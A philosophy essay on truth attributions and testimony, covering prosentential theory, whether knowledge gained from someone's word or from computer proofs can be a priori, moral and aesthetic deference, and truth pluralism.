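On the number theorist's reading, her remark regains the status of a mathematical claim. She has attributed truth to one particular claim, and by the equivalence schema that claim is true if and only if no cube is the sum of two cubes, and so on for higher powers. The mention of Fermat helped her listeners identify the claim, but he is not part of what she asserted. Her assertion could not have been false, and someone who knows which claim she means and has followed the proof can know it a priori. Listeners who have never heard of the theorem still need to look up Fermat, but they do so to understand her remark, not to gather evidence for it.

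### "That's true" as a kind of pronoun

In "Mary wanted to buy a car, but she could only afford a motorbike", the word "she" gets its reference from "Mary". Grover and colleagues proposed that "that is true" and "it is true" stand in for whole sentences as pronouns stand in for nouns. They called such phrases prosentences, a word that, as Frápolli points out, Ramsey had already used around 1929 for "yes" and "no". In *Prosentential Theory of Truth in Dorothy Grover (1936–2017)*, Proudfoot, Ulatowski and Wyatt imagine Jill complaining to a tax assessor that the state has charged too much. "That's true," he replies, "but you ought to pay it now and dispute it later." On the prosentential theory, he has said that the tax is too high, without describing Jill's statement or giving it a property called truth. "That's true" stands in for her sentence as a whole, and neither "that" nor "true" functions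 separately.

The assessor could have said "The tax is too high" himself, but then he would not have acknowledged that Jill said it first. People usually give that acknowledgment when they agree with someone or grant a point. Grover and colleagues call simple repetition a kind of plagiarism. Repetition can also change who the claim is about. If John says "I am greedy", Mary can agree by answering "That's true", but if she repeated his words she would be calling herself greedy. The theory needs rules for such cases, but so does any account of ordinary pronouns.

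Some pronouns don't stand in for names. In "If any car overheats, don't buy it", replacing "it" with "any car" would change the advice. Grover and colleagues treat general attributions of truth the same way. They read "Everything John says is true" as "For each proposition, if John said that it is true, then it is true." The phrase "it is true" is a single unit here, so one instance is "If John said that Kate is a coward, then Kate is a coward." This instance doesn't contain the word "true", as Ramsey would have wanted.

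The theory looks less natural for "Goldbach's conjecture is true", which contains neither "that is true" nor "it is true". To make it fit, Grover and her colleagues read it as a disguised version of the three-clause formula. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prosentential Theory of Truth* objects that nothing in the sentence suggests a hidden "for some" or "for every", and that people use "true" outside those two phrases far too often for this reading to be plausible. Robert Brandom replied by dropping the requirement that prosentences be unbroken units. He treats "is true" as an operator that turns any expression picking out a claim into a prosentence. "Goldbach's conjecture is true" then has the same content as the conjecture, with no hidden quantifiers.

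Brandom's version has its own difficulty. Suppose Steve says that Boudreaux won the mayoral election, and Kate replies, "What that good-for-nothing bum said is true." On Brandom's account, she has said only that Boudreaux won, but she has plainly also insulted Steve. A defender could treat the insult as a passing remark, since Steve's character has no bearing on who won. That seems reasonable for insults, but less so for "what the only eyewitness said is true", where the description may be the listener's main reason to believe the claim.

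Båve, in *Why Is a Truth-Predicate Like a Pronoun?*, doubts that comparing "true" to a pronoun explains anything. "Everything he says is true" looks just like "Everything he owns is expensive", which we can explain without a new kind of pronoun. Båve thinks that if we can always exchange "that p is true" for p, we can explain how people use "true" without mentioning pronouns.

For someone checking a blind attribution, it matters more which version of the prosentential theory is right than whether the comparison with pronouns is illuminating. On the original analysis, "Goldbach's conjecture is true" is true partly because Goldbach conjectured something, so historical evidence bears on it. On Brandom's, Goldbach's name only identifies the claim, and whether the claim is true is a purely mathematical question. The original analysis matches the historian's reading of the remark about Fermat,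 and Brandom's matches the number theorist's. Since speakers seem to use both readings, neither version fits every case.

### Opening the envelope or trusting Chen

The person holding the envelope can open it and read the slip. If she finds "17 × 23 = 391", she can do the multiplication. She needs an observation to find out what Chen wrote, and then whatever method suits the claim. She might also have to check that the handwriting is his and that there is no second claim on the back.

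She can instead leave the envelope sealed and ask how often Chen is right. Grover and colleagues imagine someone with little German who says that "Schnee ist weiss" must be true because Fritz said so. Frápolli notes that we sometimes endorse claims on authority without understanding them or even knowing what they are.

Chen's record can support "for some p, Chen wrote that p, and p" without supporting any particular p. If a listener asks "But what did X say?", as in *Kripke on truth*, a speaker who has relied only on the record can't answer. She may be nearly certain that what Chen wrote is true and still have no new opinion about salt or multiplication. If she later reads the claim on the slip, she can come to believe it because of Chen's record, though philosophers dispute whether she then knows it in the way Chen does.

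A speaker's track record depends on people having checked the speaker's earlier claims. Someone can say that Chen is right about arithmetic 95% of the time only if they, or someone they rely on, have worked through many of his claims. When people can't agree on how to check a claim, as with many moral claims, they won't agree on the speaker's record either.

### A speaker with a mixed record

Suppose Chen is right 95% of the time in arithmetic and 60% of the time in medicine, and the claim in the envelope is equally likely to come from either subject. The probability that what he wrote is true is

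0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.475 + 0.30 = 0.775.

The probability rises to 0.95 if the colleague says that the claim is about arithmetic, and falls to 0.60 if she says that it is about medicine. Either hint shows which part of Chen's record applies, though it isn't evidence about numbers or patients. The figure of 0.775 depended on the mix of subjects as well as on his accuracy. If the envelope had come from a hospital, with a 90% chance of holding a medical claim, the figure would have been 0.635.

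You could narrow the subject further. Perhaps Chen is nearly always right about addition and often wrong about long division. A narrower category fits the claim better, but it contains fewer of his past claims, so his accuracy in it is harder to estimate.

Now she opens the envelope and reads "17 × 23 = 391". Until she does the multiplication, she still gives the claim a probability of 0.95, based on Chen's arithmetic record. Then she works out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51, which makes 391. If she is certain of this proof, the claim has a probability of 1, and it would even if Chen were right only a tenth of the time. If the slip had said 381, the probability would have been 0 despite his good record. The record was evidence about whether the claim is true, and she no longer needs it once she has the proof.

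People also make mistakes in their own sums, so Chen's record is still some evidence that he is right. Suppose she gets 1% of such calculations wrong, independently of Chen, and this time her answer differs from his. The probability that he is right and she is wrong is 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0095. The probability that he is wrong and she disagrees with him is close to 0.05. So the probability that Chen is right, given that they disagree, is about 0.0095 divided by 0.0595, or 0.16, which is high enough to make it worth doing the sum again.

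### Everything Chen says

"Everything Chen says is true" has the form "for every p, if Chen said that p, then p." On the usual logical reading of "if", this covers every claim whatever, including those Chen never made, and it holds automatically if he never said anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nuel Belnap's alternative, conditional assertion, in which a speaker asserts p on the condition that Chen said it. If Chen's only statements were that gas prices, taxes and baseball players' salaries are too high, then someone who calls everything he said true has asserted those three claims and nothing more. If he said nothing, she has asserted nothing. Either way, a single false statement by Chen is enough to refute her. (When the claims come from several subjects, truth pluralists also have to say in what way the general attribution is true.)

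Even a very reliable speaker may fail this standard. If Chen makes 100 claims, each with a 99% chance of being true independently of the others, the probability that all of them are true is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.366,

or about 37%. With 69 claims it is already down to a half. To have a 95% chance that all 100 are true, each would need to be about 99.95% likely.

Independence makes a large difference, because the probability that everything a speaker says is true depends on whether mistakes tend to come together, as well as on how likely each claim is. Suppose Chen copied all 100 claims from a table that is either entirely right, with a probability of 99%, or entirely wrong. Each claim is still 99% likely, and so is "everything Chen said is true". If he instead makes exactly one mistake in every hundred claims, at an unpredictable place, each claim is still 99% likely, but "everything Chen said is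 true" is certainly false.

When there are too many claims to check, people check a sample. Suppose Chen has made 10,000 claims, and an auditor picks 100 at random, checks each by its own method and finds no mistakes. If 3% of the claims were false, she would find no mistakes only about 5% of the time, so she has fairly strong evidence that the rate is lower than that. But if 2% were false, she would still have about a 13% chance of finding none, and if exactly one of the 10,000 were false, she would miss it 99% of the time. A single mistake in the sample would have shown that not all the claims are true. Finding none gives her good reason to trust the next claim she draws from the same 10,000, but it is weak evidence that all of them are true.

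The result also applies only to the kind of claims the auditor sampled. If nine in ten of Chen's claims are about arithmetic and the rest are about medicine, his overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 91.5%. A patient who relied on that figure would trust his medical claims far too much. A sample of last year's claims may also not represent next year's, especially if Chen has switched to law. He might also have known which claims the auditor would check and taken more care over them.

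You can sometimes show that everything a source says is true without listing or sampling its statements, because one argument covers every case. A programmer might prove that a program for multiplying whole numbers never prints a wrong product. She could then say that everything it prints is true, even answers nobody will ever read. To say the same of the machine on her desk, she would also need evidence that it is running that program and that its hardware works.

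## Does a claim accepted on someone's word keep its epistemic status?

Suppose the slip in Chen's envelope says "65,537 is prime." Chen knows this because he divided the number by each of the 54 primes below its square root, which is about 256, and got a remainder every time. Someone who opens the envelope and trusts him hasn't divided anything. If a friend challenged her, she could reason like this:

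Chen wrote that 65,537 is prime.

What Chen wrote is true.

So 65,537 is prime.

She arrives at the claim that Chen proved, but she had to see what he wrote and rely on his track record to believe it. Chen knows the claim a priori, while she seems to know it by observation. Philosophers who work on testimony (anything people tell one another) disagree about whether she has to reason this way, and about whether Chen has to know the claim before she can learn it from him.

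### Learning what the speaker doesn't know

On the transmission view, testimony spreads knowledge but doesn't create it. A hearer can learn something from a speaker only if the speaker knows it. When the speaker does know it, the hearer learns it by accepting his word, if she has no reason to doubt it. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a chain of testimony has to start with someone who knows the claim directly, for instance through perception.

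Jennifer Lackey has argued against the view that a speaker must know something for a hearer to learn it from their testimony since her 1999 paper "Testimonial Knowledge and Transmission". In her best-known example, a schoolteacher rejects evolution on religious grounds but thinks she has a duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports. She tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the children believe her. The teacher doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it, but Lackey thinks the children come to know it.

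A defender of transmission can reply that the biologists behind the lesson do know, and that their knowledge reaches the children through a teacher who lacks it. Lackey has other examples that block this reply. In one, a surgeon has wrongly told a woman that her vision is malfunctioning. She ignores the warning, sees a badger and tells a friend about it. She arguably doesn't know there was a badger, because she has no answer to the surgeon's warning. Her friend, who has never heard of the surgeon, seems to learn about the badger from her.

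Lackey also describes a woman whose brain damage makes her mistake deer for horses and then lie by calling them "deer". Her reports of deer are reliable, although she never believes them. This example is easier to resist, since one could say that her listeners are using her as an instrument, like a thermometer whose two faults cancel out. The badger example lacks this oddity, because the woman in it has working eyes and sincerely reports what she saw.

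Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, reports that Tyler Burge, who had defended a version of the transmission view, eventually conceded that a hearer may know something that nobody in the chain knows, as long as the chain as a whole is still a good route to the truth. A speaker's knowledge doesn't guarantee the hearer's either. Lackey imagines a hearer who trusts one person so compulsively that he would believe her whatever she said. Even if she knows what she tells him, he doesn't seem to learn it.

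The schoolchildren can therefore know that what their teacher said is true while she would deny it.

### Burge on knowing a theorem a priori

Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) starts from Descartes's view of long deductions. Nobody can hold a forty-page proof in mind at once, so a mathematician on the last page relies on her memory of having proved a lemma on the third. Burge agreed with Descartes that she still knows the theorem a priori. Her memory keeps the lemma available, but "I remember proving the lemma" isn't a step in her proof. Duede and Davey's *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that if it were, mathematical papers would be full of claims about their authors' memories.

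Burge thought another person's words could work the same way. Graham illustrates the idea with Sally, who knows a priori that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick. Rick has never tested the number, but on Burge's view he can now know a priori that it is prime. Burge thought most of us knew Pythagoras's theorem this way before we learned a proof.

The argument starts from the premise that we are entitled to believe what people tell us unless we have a reason for doubt. Followers of David Hume reject this because they think a hearer needs evidence from experience that speakers of this kind are usually correct. If they are right, Rick's knowledge is empirical from the start.

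Burge also needed cases in which a hearer can understand a claim without consulting her surroundings. She seems to need only the language to understand "2 is a prime number", whereas she has to see what the speaker is pointing at to understand "that is brand new". Some philosophers of language doubt that knowing the language is ever enough, since a hearer may have to use the context to rule out a joke or an unusual use of a word.

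Rick still has to hear Sally, and Burge's most disputed premise was that hearing her only triggers his understanding and is not part of what justifies his belief. He compared it to looking at a diagram in geometry. A student may need the diagram to follow a proof, but her grasp of the proof, not her eyesight, justifies her belief in the theorem. He also imagined creatures whose assertions pass directly from one brain to another by some reliable physical process. They could understand one another without using their senses, so he thought that perception might be inessential to our justification too.

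If this is right, Rick's entitlement to believe Sally is a priori, and whether his knowledge is a priori depends on whether hers is. Graham contrasts Rick with Rachel, who learns from Steve that housecats are smaller than koalas. Rachel's entitlement to believe Steve is also a priori on Burge's view, but her knowledge is empirical because Steve's is.

### Malmgren's reply, and Burge's change of mind

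Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, argues that testimony never yields a priori knowledge. To learn something from a speaker, she says, a hearer needs a justified belief about what the speaker said, and only observation can justify that belief. Because the belief is part of the hearer's reason for accepting the claim, the hearer's knowledge of the claim is empirical too.

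Burge could accept that hearers have beliefs about what speakers say but deny that these beliefs are among their reasons. Malmgren answers by looking at how people defend what they know. If someone asks you to justify your belief that it is raining, you may say "John told me." Suppose instead that John showed you a proof of a theorem. You might mention him when asked how you came to know the theorem, but when asked to justify it, you will go through the proof.

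She also thinks Burge's position makes ordinary learning from testimony look abnormal. Normally, when one belief causes another and also supports it, the person holds the second belief partly because of that support. Malmgren borrows an exception in which a man knows there are seven boys in a room. A hypnotist has arranged for the man's next belief, whatever it is, to make him believe that there are twelve children. His next belief happens to be that there are five girls. It supports the conclusion and causes him to believe it, but it isn't his reason for believing it. Malmgren finds it very odd to suppose that everyone who learns from testimony is in a similar condition.

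Malmgren herself proposes that an adult hearer infers the best explanation of why John said what he said. The explanation is that John said it partly because he believes it, and believes it partly because it is true. Most of this reasoning is unconscious. Tony Coady had objected to such accounts on the grounds that people learn why others say and believe things largely from what others tell them, so testimony can't rest entirely on these inferences. Malmgren answers that young children may move directly from "John said so" to the claim. Since they still start from a belief about what John said, their knowledge is also empirical.

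Graham defends Burge's original view against some of these objections. Malmgren argues, for example, that you can know that someone asserted a claim only by knowing that a particular person asserted it, which takes observation. Graham replies that understanding an assertion and recognising the speaker are separate abilities, and that a hearer could know that someone asserted a claim without knowing that a particular person did. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Malmgren's question about justification. Rick may not care who told him that 65,537 is prime, but he would presumably give up the belief if he discovered that nobody had told him.

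By 2011, Burge had abandoned the claim that hearers can know a priori what someone has asserted, and with it the claim that they can gain a priori knowledge by testimony. Graham traces the change to Burge's later work on perception. For human beings, reliably understanding an utterance includes reliably perceiving it, so perception is part of what makes Rick's belief a good one. The creatures who communicate without using their senses show only that some other kind of mind might do better.

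The comparison with diagrams also fails. A student who misreads her teacher's diagram may still find a valid proof, and her mistake doesn't weaken it. If Rick mishears the number Sally mentioned, he has no proof to rely on. Burge concluded that the justification we get from testimony is always empirical, though sometimes "barely empirical". Graham found that some of his audiences couldn't see why anyone had taken the original claims seriously, while others thought Burge should never have given them up.

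### The four-colour theorem

People can also learn from a computer that a theorem is true. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that reduced the problem to 1,834 cases. A computer took more than a month to check them, according to Duede and Davey, and nobody has yet found a proof that a person could check without a computer.

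Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians know the theorem only by experience. Since no one can go through the whole proof, he thought, their belief depends on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. That premise is about equipment, and people learn whether equipment is reliable by testing it. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his further conclusion that anyone who accepts the result as a theorem has changed the meaning of "proof".

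Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that even if the theorem rests partly on experience, this is nothing new, because mathematics had in some sense always been empirical. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper relies on her pencil marks staying where she put them and on not having skipped a line. If such reliance makes a result empirical, much of ordinary arithmetic is empirical too.

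In "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), written before he changed his mind, Burge instead denied that Appel and Haken needed the premise about reliable programs. As Duede and Davey reconstruct the argument, people have a default right to trust the resources they reason with, such as memory or the eyesight they use to read their own notes. This right doesn't extend to a thermometer, because trusting one goes beyond reasoning. But it does cover the computer, which carried out the checks that Appel and Haken would have done themselves, only faster and without getting tired. They inferred the theorem from the reasoning it had done for them, just as a mathematician infers a theorem from remembered steps.

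On this view, Appel and Haken could trust the machine without evidence that it was working properly, as long as they had no evidence that it wasn't. They had tested the program beforehand, but Burge's defenders say the tests showed that the machine could do this reasoning and weren't part of the reason for believing the theorem. Tymoczko's followers can object that this distinction is hard to draw in practice. If the tests had gone badly, Appel and Haken would have had no right to believe the result, which suggests that the successful tests were part of what gave them that right.

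Appel and Haken knew what their program did at every stage, but most people who believe the four-colour theorem have never seen the program. They have only heard that two mathematicians wrote one and that others approved of it. Even if Burge was right about Appel and Haken, these people are in Rick's position.

### When nobody can follow the computer

Duede and Davey accept Burge's argument about the four-colour theorem but think it fails for neural networks. Appel and Haken could say, at any point, which case their program was examining and how. Duede and Davey call such a program "mathematically transparent". Training a neural network adjusts a huge number of internal values. Its programmers understand the training procedure but generally can't say what rule the finished network follows.

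They imagine a network that has learned to tell which graphs (points joined by lines) can be coloured with four colours, and that has never made a mistake in tests. When a mathematician gives it Appel and Haken's cases, it classifies all of them as colourable within about a minute. She now has strong evidence for the theorem, but it comes from the network's record. Burge had earlier made the same point about a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can understand. If he has nearly always been right, people have good inductive grounds to believe him, but they don't acquire the kind of a priori warrant that Appel and Haken had.

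An opaque system can still produce something that people can check. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a result that an AI system did much of the work to discover and that human mathematicians then checked and presented. Duede and Davey discuss an earlier example, cap sets. A cap set here is a collection of lists of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The largest known cap set had 496 lists until researchers found one with 512, using a language model to write and improve programs that searched for bigger ones.

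Duede and Davey say that a mathematician can easily check this collection and so know a priori that it is a cap set. "Easily" may be optimistic. For any two lists, exactly one third list would break the rule, so a direct check has to make sure that this third list is missing for each of

512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816

pairs. Unless the collection has enough symmetry to shorten the work, most people would give this job to a simple program. They would then be relying on a computer, though on one whose every step they understand.

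Duede and Davey propose a solution for proofs too long for anyone to read. A language model writes its proof in a formal language, and a separate program checks that each step follows by an accepted rule. Nobody needs to understand how the model found the proof. If the checker finds no errors, Duede and Davey think we know the theorem a priori from the checker's output, as Appel and Haken knew the four-color theorem.

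Duede and Davey's argument relies on Burge's 1998 paper, and they don't discuss his later change of mind. Someone who runs the checker has to read its report correctly. If she took "17 errors found" for "no errors found", she would have no understanding of the proof to fall back on, just as Rick has none if he mishears Sally. By the standard Burge later accepted, her knowledge seems at least barely empirical. Duede and Davey could answer that reading a report is like reading one's own notes. But a mathematician can usually follow the reasoning in her notes again, and nobody can do that with a proof too long to read.

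The contrast between the checker and the neural network doesn't depend on who is right about the a priori. A person who understands the checker knows why it would catch a false step in any proof, even one unlike any it has checked before. The network's perfect record covers only the graphs it was tested on, and Appel and Haken's cases might differ from those graphs in some way nobody has noticed.

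### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, it is uncontroversial that a friend's word can justify you in believing that a taco truck is open. It is much less clear that her word alone can justify you in believing that eating the truck's beef is wrong, or that the mural on its side is beautiful.

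Taking a witness's word for what the man who went to the football match had promised is no more puzzling than taking the chemist's word. The puzzling case is a listener who knows all the relevant facts but can't decide whether the man did wrong, and so adopts a friend's verdict.

Alison Hills discusses such a listener in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009). Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know this, but says she lacks moral understanding. On Hills's account, that includes being able to explain in her own words why eating meat is wrong, and to work out what to say about a similar case when some of the reasons change. If the friend tells her that the reason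 is animal suffering, Eleanor may know that too and still be unable to say whether it would be wrong to eat an animal that had died painlessly of old age.

Hills thinks this matters because people should act well for the right reasons. When Eleanor refuses a steak because her friend said eating it is wrong, she isn't responding to whatever makes it wrong. She will also have trouble justifying herself to anyone who doesn't trust her friend.

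Paulina Sliwa, in "In Defense of Moral Testimony" (2012), replies that people often ask for moral advice, and that this is often sensible. Someone deciding whether to report a colleague may suspect that her dislike of him is affecting her judgement, and ask a friend who has nothing at stake. David Enoch's "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014) argues from the risk of harming others. Suppose I tend to support my country's wars at first and regret it later, while a friend usually judges them correctly from the start. If I back the next war against her advice because I want to rely on my own understanding, I risk other people's lives. Enoch agrees that moral understanding is valuable but doesn't think its value justifies the risk.

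These replies seem to succeed against a general ban on moral deference, but they are compatible with Hills's claim that the listener is missing something. A student who accepts Pythagoras's theorem from a teacher is missing something similar. He may know the theorem but be unable to say why it fails for triangles without a right angle. We don't usually blame him, because people may leave mathematics to experts, but we expect every adult to understand why breaking promises is usually wrong.

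In "Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism" (2011), Sarah McGrath points out another difference. We can check a weather forecaster's record by looking out of the window, but we have no comparable way to find out who is usually right about morals. To decide whether her friend is reliable, Eleanor would have to compare the friend's verdicts with her own moral judgements, which are what she was unsure about. This makes it harder for Eleanor to know that she has chosen the right friend to ask, though it doesn't show that the friend is unreliable.

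### Taking someone's word about beauty

Richard Wollheim gave the name "acquaintance principle" to the idea that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the object, and that people can pass them on only within very narrow limits. He contrasted these judgements with moral knowledge, which he thought people could pass on. Immanuel Kant had earlier described a young poet who keeps believing that his poem is beautiful, even when the public and his friends disagree. Kant thought the poet was right not to give in just to win their approval, though his taste might improve with practice.

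The way people talk fits the principle. "The mural is beautiful, but I've never seen it" sounds odd, while "The mural is enormous, but I've never seen it" doesn't. Putting "it is true that" in front of the odd sentence makes it no better. But "The mural must be beautiful, to judge from what she told me" sounds normal. This suggests that a person who hasn't seen the mural may have good grounds for believing it is beautiful but lacks the standing to say so flatly.

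People also often act on aesthetic testimony, as when they travel to see buildings that others have called beautiful or choose films on the advice of friends. No painting by the ancient Greek artist Apelles survives, but many people believe his work was beautiful because ancient writers said so. If testimony gave them no reason to believe this, their belief would be as baseless as a guess.

In "How to Be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony" (2011), Robert Hopkins distinguishes two explanations of what might be wrong with such beliefs. Either testimony can't supply aesthetic knowledge, or it can, but a further norm requires people to form their aesthetic opinions for themselves. He favours the second, which is compatible with the evidence about Apelles. Aaron Meskin gave a more modest explanation in 2004, that people hesitate to trust aesthetic testimony because so much of it is unreliable.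 Snobbery and fashion influence what people praise, and it is hard to tell which critics they have influenced. But unreliability can't be the full explanation, since "The mural is beautiful, but I've never seen it" sounds odd even when the speaker heard about it from an excellent critic.

### What reaches the hearer

When Chen tells someone that 65,537 is prime, the listener accepts the same claim he proved. It could not have been false, and anyone with enough patience can know it a priori. These are facts about the claim, so they hold whether she learned it from a proof or from a slip of paper, whereas how she knows it is a fact about her. If Malmgren and the later Burge are right, she knows by observation what Chen knows by proof, which is not paradoxical.

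How well supported a claim is can go down on the way. If a report passes through ten people and each has a 2% chance of garbling it, it has only a 0.98^10, or about 82%, chance of arriving intact. But a hearer can also end up with better support than any of the people she relies on. Suppose that 30% of the proofs submitted to a journal contain a serious mistake, that a referee misses such a mistake 20% of the time, and that referees never reject a correct proof. After one referee has accepted a proof, the probability that it contains a serious mistake is

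(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.079.

If three referees accept it independently, the probability is

(0.3 × 0.2³) / (0.3 × 0.2³ + 0.7) ≈ 0.003.

An editor who hasn't read the proof but knows about all three reports has more reason to trust it than a referee who knows only her own. The editor still couldn't explain why the theorem is true, and if a reader found a gap in the proof, she would have to ask a referee whether it mattered.

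## If subjects differ in how their claims are true, how is a truth attribution true?

Chen proved that 65,537 is prime, while his colleague learned it from a slip of paper. They know it in different ways, but nobody would say that the claim is true in different ways for the two of them. Similarly, mathematicians prove their claims and chemists test theirs, but this doesn't show that the claims are true in different ways. Misak (2026), who defends a pragmatist theory of truth, accepts that different subjects have different methods for finding out what is true, but holds that there is only one property of truth.

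Most truth pluralists think that "7 is prime", "this jar contains salt" and "breaking that promise was wrong" may differ in what their truth consists in, as well as in how we verify them. If so, we can ask in which of these ways "what Chen said is true" is true.

### Why one theory doesn't seem to fit every subject

According to correspondence theories, a claim is true if it represents the world as it is. For simple claims, Lynch says that the belief that a thing has a property is true if and only if the object picked out by the believer's concept of the thing has the property picked out by their concept of the property. On one common account, the connection between a concept and its object is causal. For example, the concept of salt is connected to salt because people have tasted and spilled it, and its presence tends to make them think of it.

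According to Stewart Shapiro's review of Lynch's *Truth as One and Many* (2009) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Lynch infers that correspondence can only be the right account where the things we think about can affect us. "If we are to correspond, we must respond," Lynch writes. Nobody has had physical contact with the number 7, and it is doubtful that wrongness causes moral beliefs in the way that salt causes beliefs about salt. Wright has a similar worry about comedy. He is willing to say it's true that a joke is funny, but he doesn't want that to commit him to comic facts "out there."

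Coherence theories, on which a claim is true if it fits into the right system of claims, have the opposite problem. They look plausible for "7 is prime", which follows from the axioms of arithmetic. But a detailed and consistent set of beliefs about what is in a jar can still be wrong if somebody swapped the contents overnight.

Each theory of what truth consists in seems right for some subjects and wrong for others, a difficulty Lynch calls the scope problem. Wright thinks the traditional debate between these theories got nowhere because everyone said something plausible about a favourite subject and then extended it to all the others.

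One could avoid the question by denying that moral or comic claims are ever true, but pluralists resist this because people use such claims much as they use others. They negate them, put them after "if", and say things like "I used to think that eating meat was wrong, but I was mistaken." Wright thinks that a sentence is capable of truth if it has this sort of grammar and there are accepted standards for when to assert it. Deflationists agree that moral claims can be true but deny that their truth consists in anything. Pluralists want to explain what it consists in.

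Shapiro doubts that the scope problem is clear. His example is "My tire is inflated with nitrogen". Nitrogen has no colour or smell, and the simple causal story about salt won't explain how anyone's concept picks it out. A correspondence theorist who wants to cover nitrogen and gravitational fields will need a much more sophisticated account, which Shapiro thinks will no longer require our minds to respond causally to what we think about. If he is right, the argument that correspondence can't apply to numbers loses its main premise. There might still be a scope problem, but nobody can tell until correspondence theorists fill in the details.

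### Wright: one concept, several properties

People had the concept of water, as the clear liquid that fills lakes, long before chemists discovered hydrogen and found out what property that liquid has. Wright similarly distinguishes the concept of truth, which he thinks is the same in every subject, from the property that makes claims fall under it, which may vary. He allows that a realist's conception of that property might suit some subjects and an anti-realist's others.

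To describe the concept, he collects principles that connect truth with assertion, negation, evidence and so on. They include the equivalence schema and the principle that to assert a claim is to present it as true. Others are that a claim can be true without being justified, or justified without being true, and that a claim that is ever true is always true, allowing for changes of tense.

We can test whether truth in a subject consists in some property by replacing "true" with the name of that property and checking whether the principles still hold. One candidate is superassertibility, Wright's notion of lasting warrant. The principle about justification still holds for it. A claim can be superassertible even if nobody has justified it yet, since it is enough that somebody could, and a claim justified today may not be superassertible, since later evidence may undermine it. The equivalence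 schema holds only where every truth can be known, so superassertibility may pass the test for claims about jokes but probably not for claims about undetectable uranium.

Douglas Edwards objects that this test faces a dilemma. If the principles are about all claims, superassertibility fails them because of the uranium example, and perhaps only truth itself passes. If we restrict the principles to comedy, they may become controversial theory rather than platitudes. Wright replies that the wording can stay general while the range of "every claim" varies. A host who says "everyone has arrived" means everyone she invited, and a principle about every claim can likewise cover only the claims under discussion.

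Wright considered other ways for truth to be many. The meaning of "true" might stretch from subject to subject, as the meaning of "fix" does when people fix dinner, a race or a car. Or truth might be like Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of games, which have overlapping similarities but no single feature in common. Wright found neither idea promising. A game can lack several of the usual features of games, but he thinks a truth property has to satisfy every principle on the finished list.

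### Lynch: one property, manifested in several

Lynch thinks a single concept of truth is not enough. Chemists and moral philosophers both aim at truth, and he argues that a single aim for all inquiry requires a single property to aim at. His theory is meant to supply one while still allowing claims in different subjects to be true in different ways.

He starts from a short list of "core truisms", which people can't reject wholesale without changing the subject:

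Objectivity: a belief is true if and only if things are as the believer takes them to be.

Norm of belief: the claims that it is correct to believe, at least at first sight, are exactly the true ones.

End of inquiry: all else equal, people who inquire into something do well to aim at true beliefs about it.

Together the truisms describe a role. In his earlier work, Lynch said that a claim is true if it has some property that plays this role. Functionalists about the mind similarly hold that pain is whatever state plays a certain role in a creature, so it might be one state in humans and another in octopuses. On Lynch's account, all truths share the property of having a property that plays the truth role. But Lynch came to doubt that this second-order property itself fits the truisms. If it doesn't, then by the theory's own test it isn't truth.

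*Truth as One and Many* says instead that truth is the property that essentially has the features described in the truisms. Other properties can "manifest" truth. A property does so if we can know a priori that its features include truth's essential features.

For claims about jars, the manifesting property is supposed to be correspondence. A belief about a jar corresponds to reality if and only if things are as the believer takes them to be, and it is correct to hold the belief if and only if it corresponds. Corresponding beliefs about jars are also worth having. So correspondence has all of truth's features and some of its own, such as depending on a causal link between salt and thoughts about salt. For moral claims, Lynch proposes a relative of superassertibility. Roughly, "breaking that promise was wrong" has this property if believing it would belong to a coherent system of beliefs at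 some stage of inquiry and at every later stage. If that property also has truth's essential features, it is another way of being true. The relation of these properties to truth resembles that of red and blue to being coloured, although Lynch doesn't claim the two relations are exactly the same.

Wright found a problem in the definition. If Lynch is right, being manifested by correspondence and superassertibility seems essential to truth. Anything that manifests truth must have all its essential features, so correspondence would itself have to be manifested by correspondence and superassertibility, which makes no sense. Lynch could answer that only the features in the truisms are essential. He would then have to explain why being manifested in several ways, his theory's main claim about truth, isn't essential to it.

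Edwards proposes a simpler arrangement, based on Michael Dummett's comparison between truth and winning. A chess player wins by checkmate and a football team wins by scoring more goals, but each has the same property of having won. Edwards suggests that a moral claim might likewise be true because it coheres and a claim about a jar because it corresponds, while truth is the same in both cases. He only needs coherence to determine which moral claims are true, not to contain truth's features. In his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Edwards notes that he still has to explain where the rules for each subject come from. People made up the rules of chess, but presumably nobody decided that moral claims would be true by coherence.

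### What decides which way a claim is true?

Pluralists usually answer that how a claim is true depends on its domain. In Lynch's book, the concepts that make up a claim determine its domain, and concepts differ in kind according to the properties they stand for and how they are related to those properties. "7 is prime" belongs to mathematics because the concepts of 7 and of being prime are mathematical. Each simple claim belongs to exactly one domain and couldn't have belonged to any other.

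Wyatt, in *Domains, plural truth, and mixed atomic propositions*, points out that philosophers use "domain" to mean either a subject matter, such as numbers, or a class of claims, such as claims about numbers. He calls the subject matter a topic and keeps "domain" for the class of claims.

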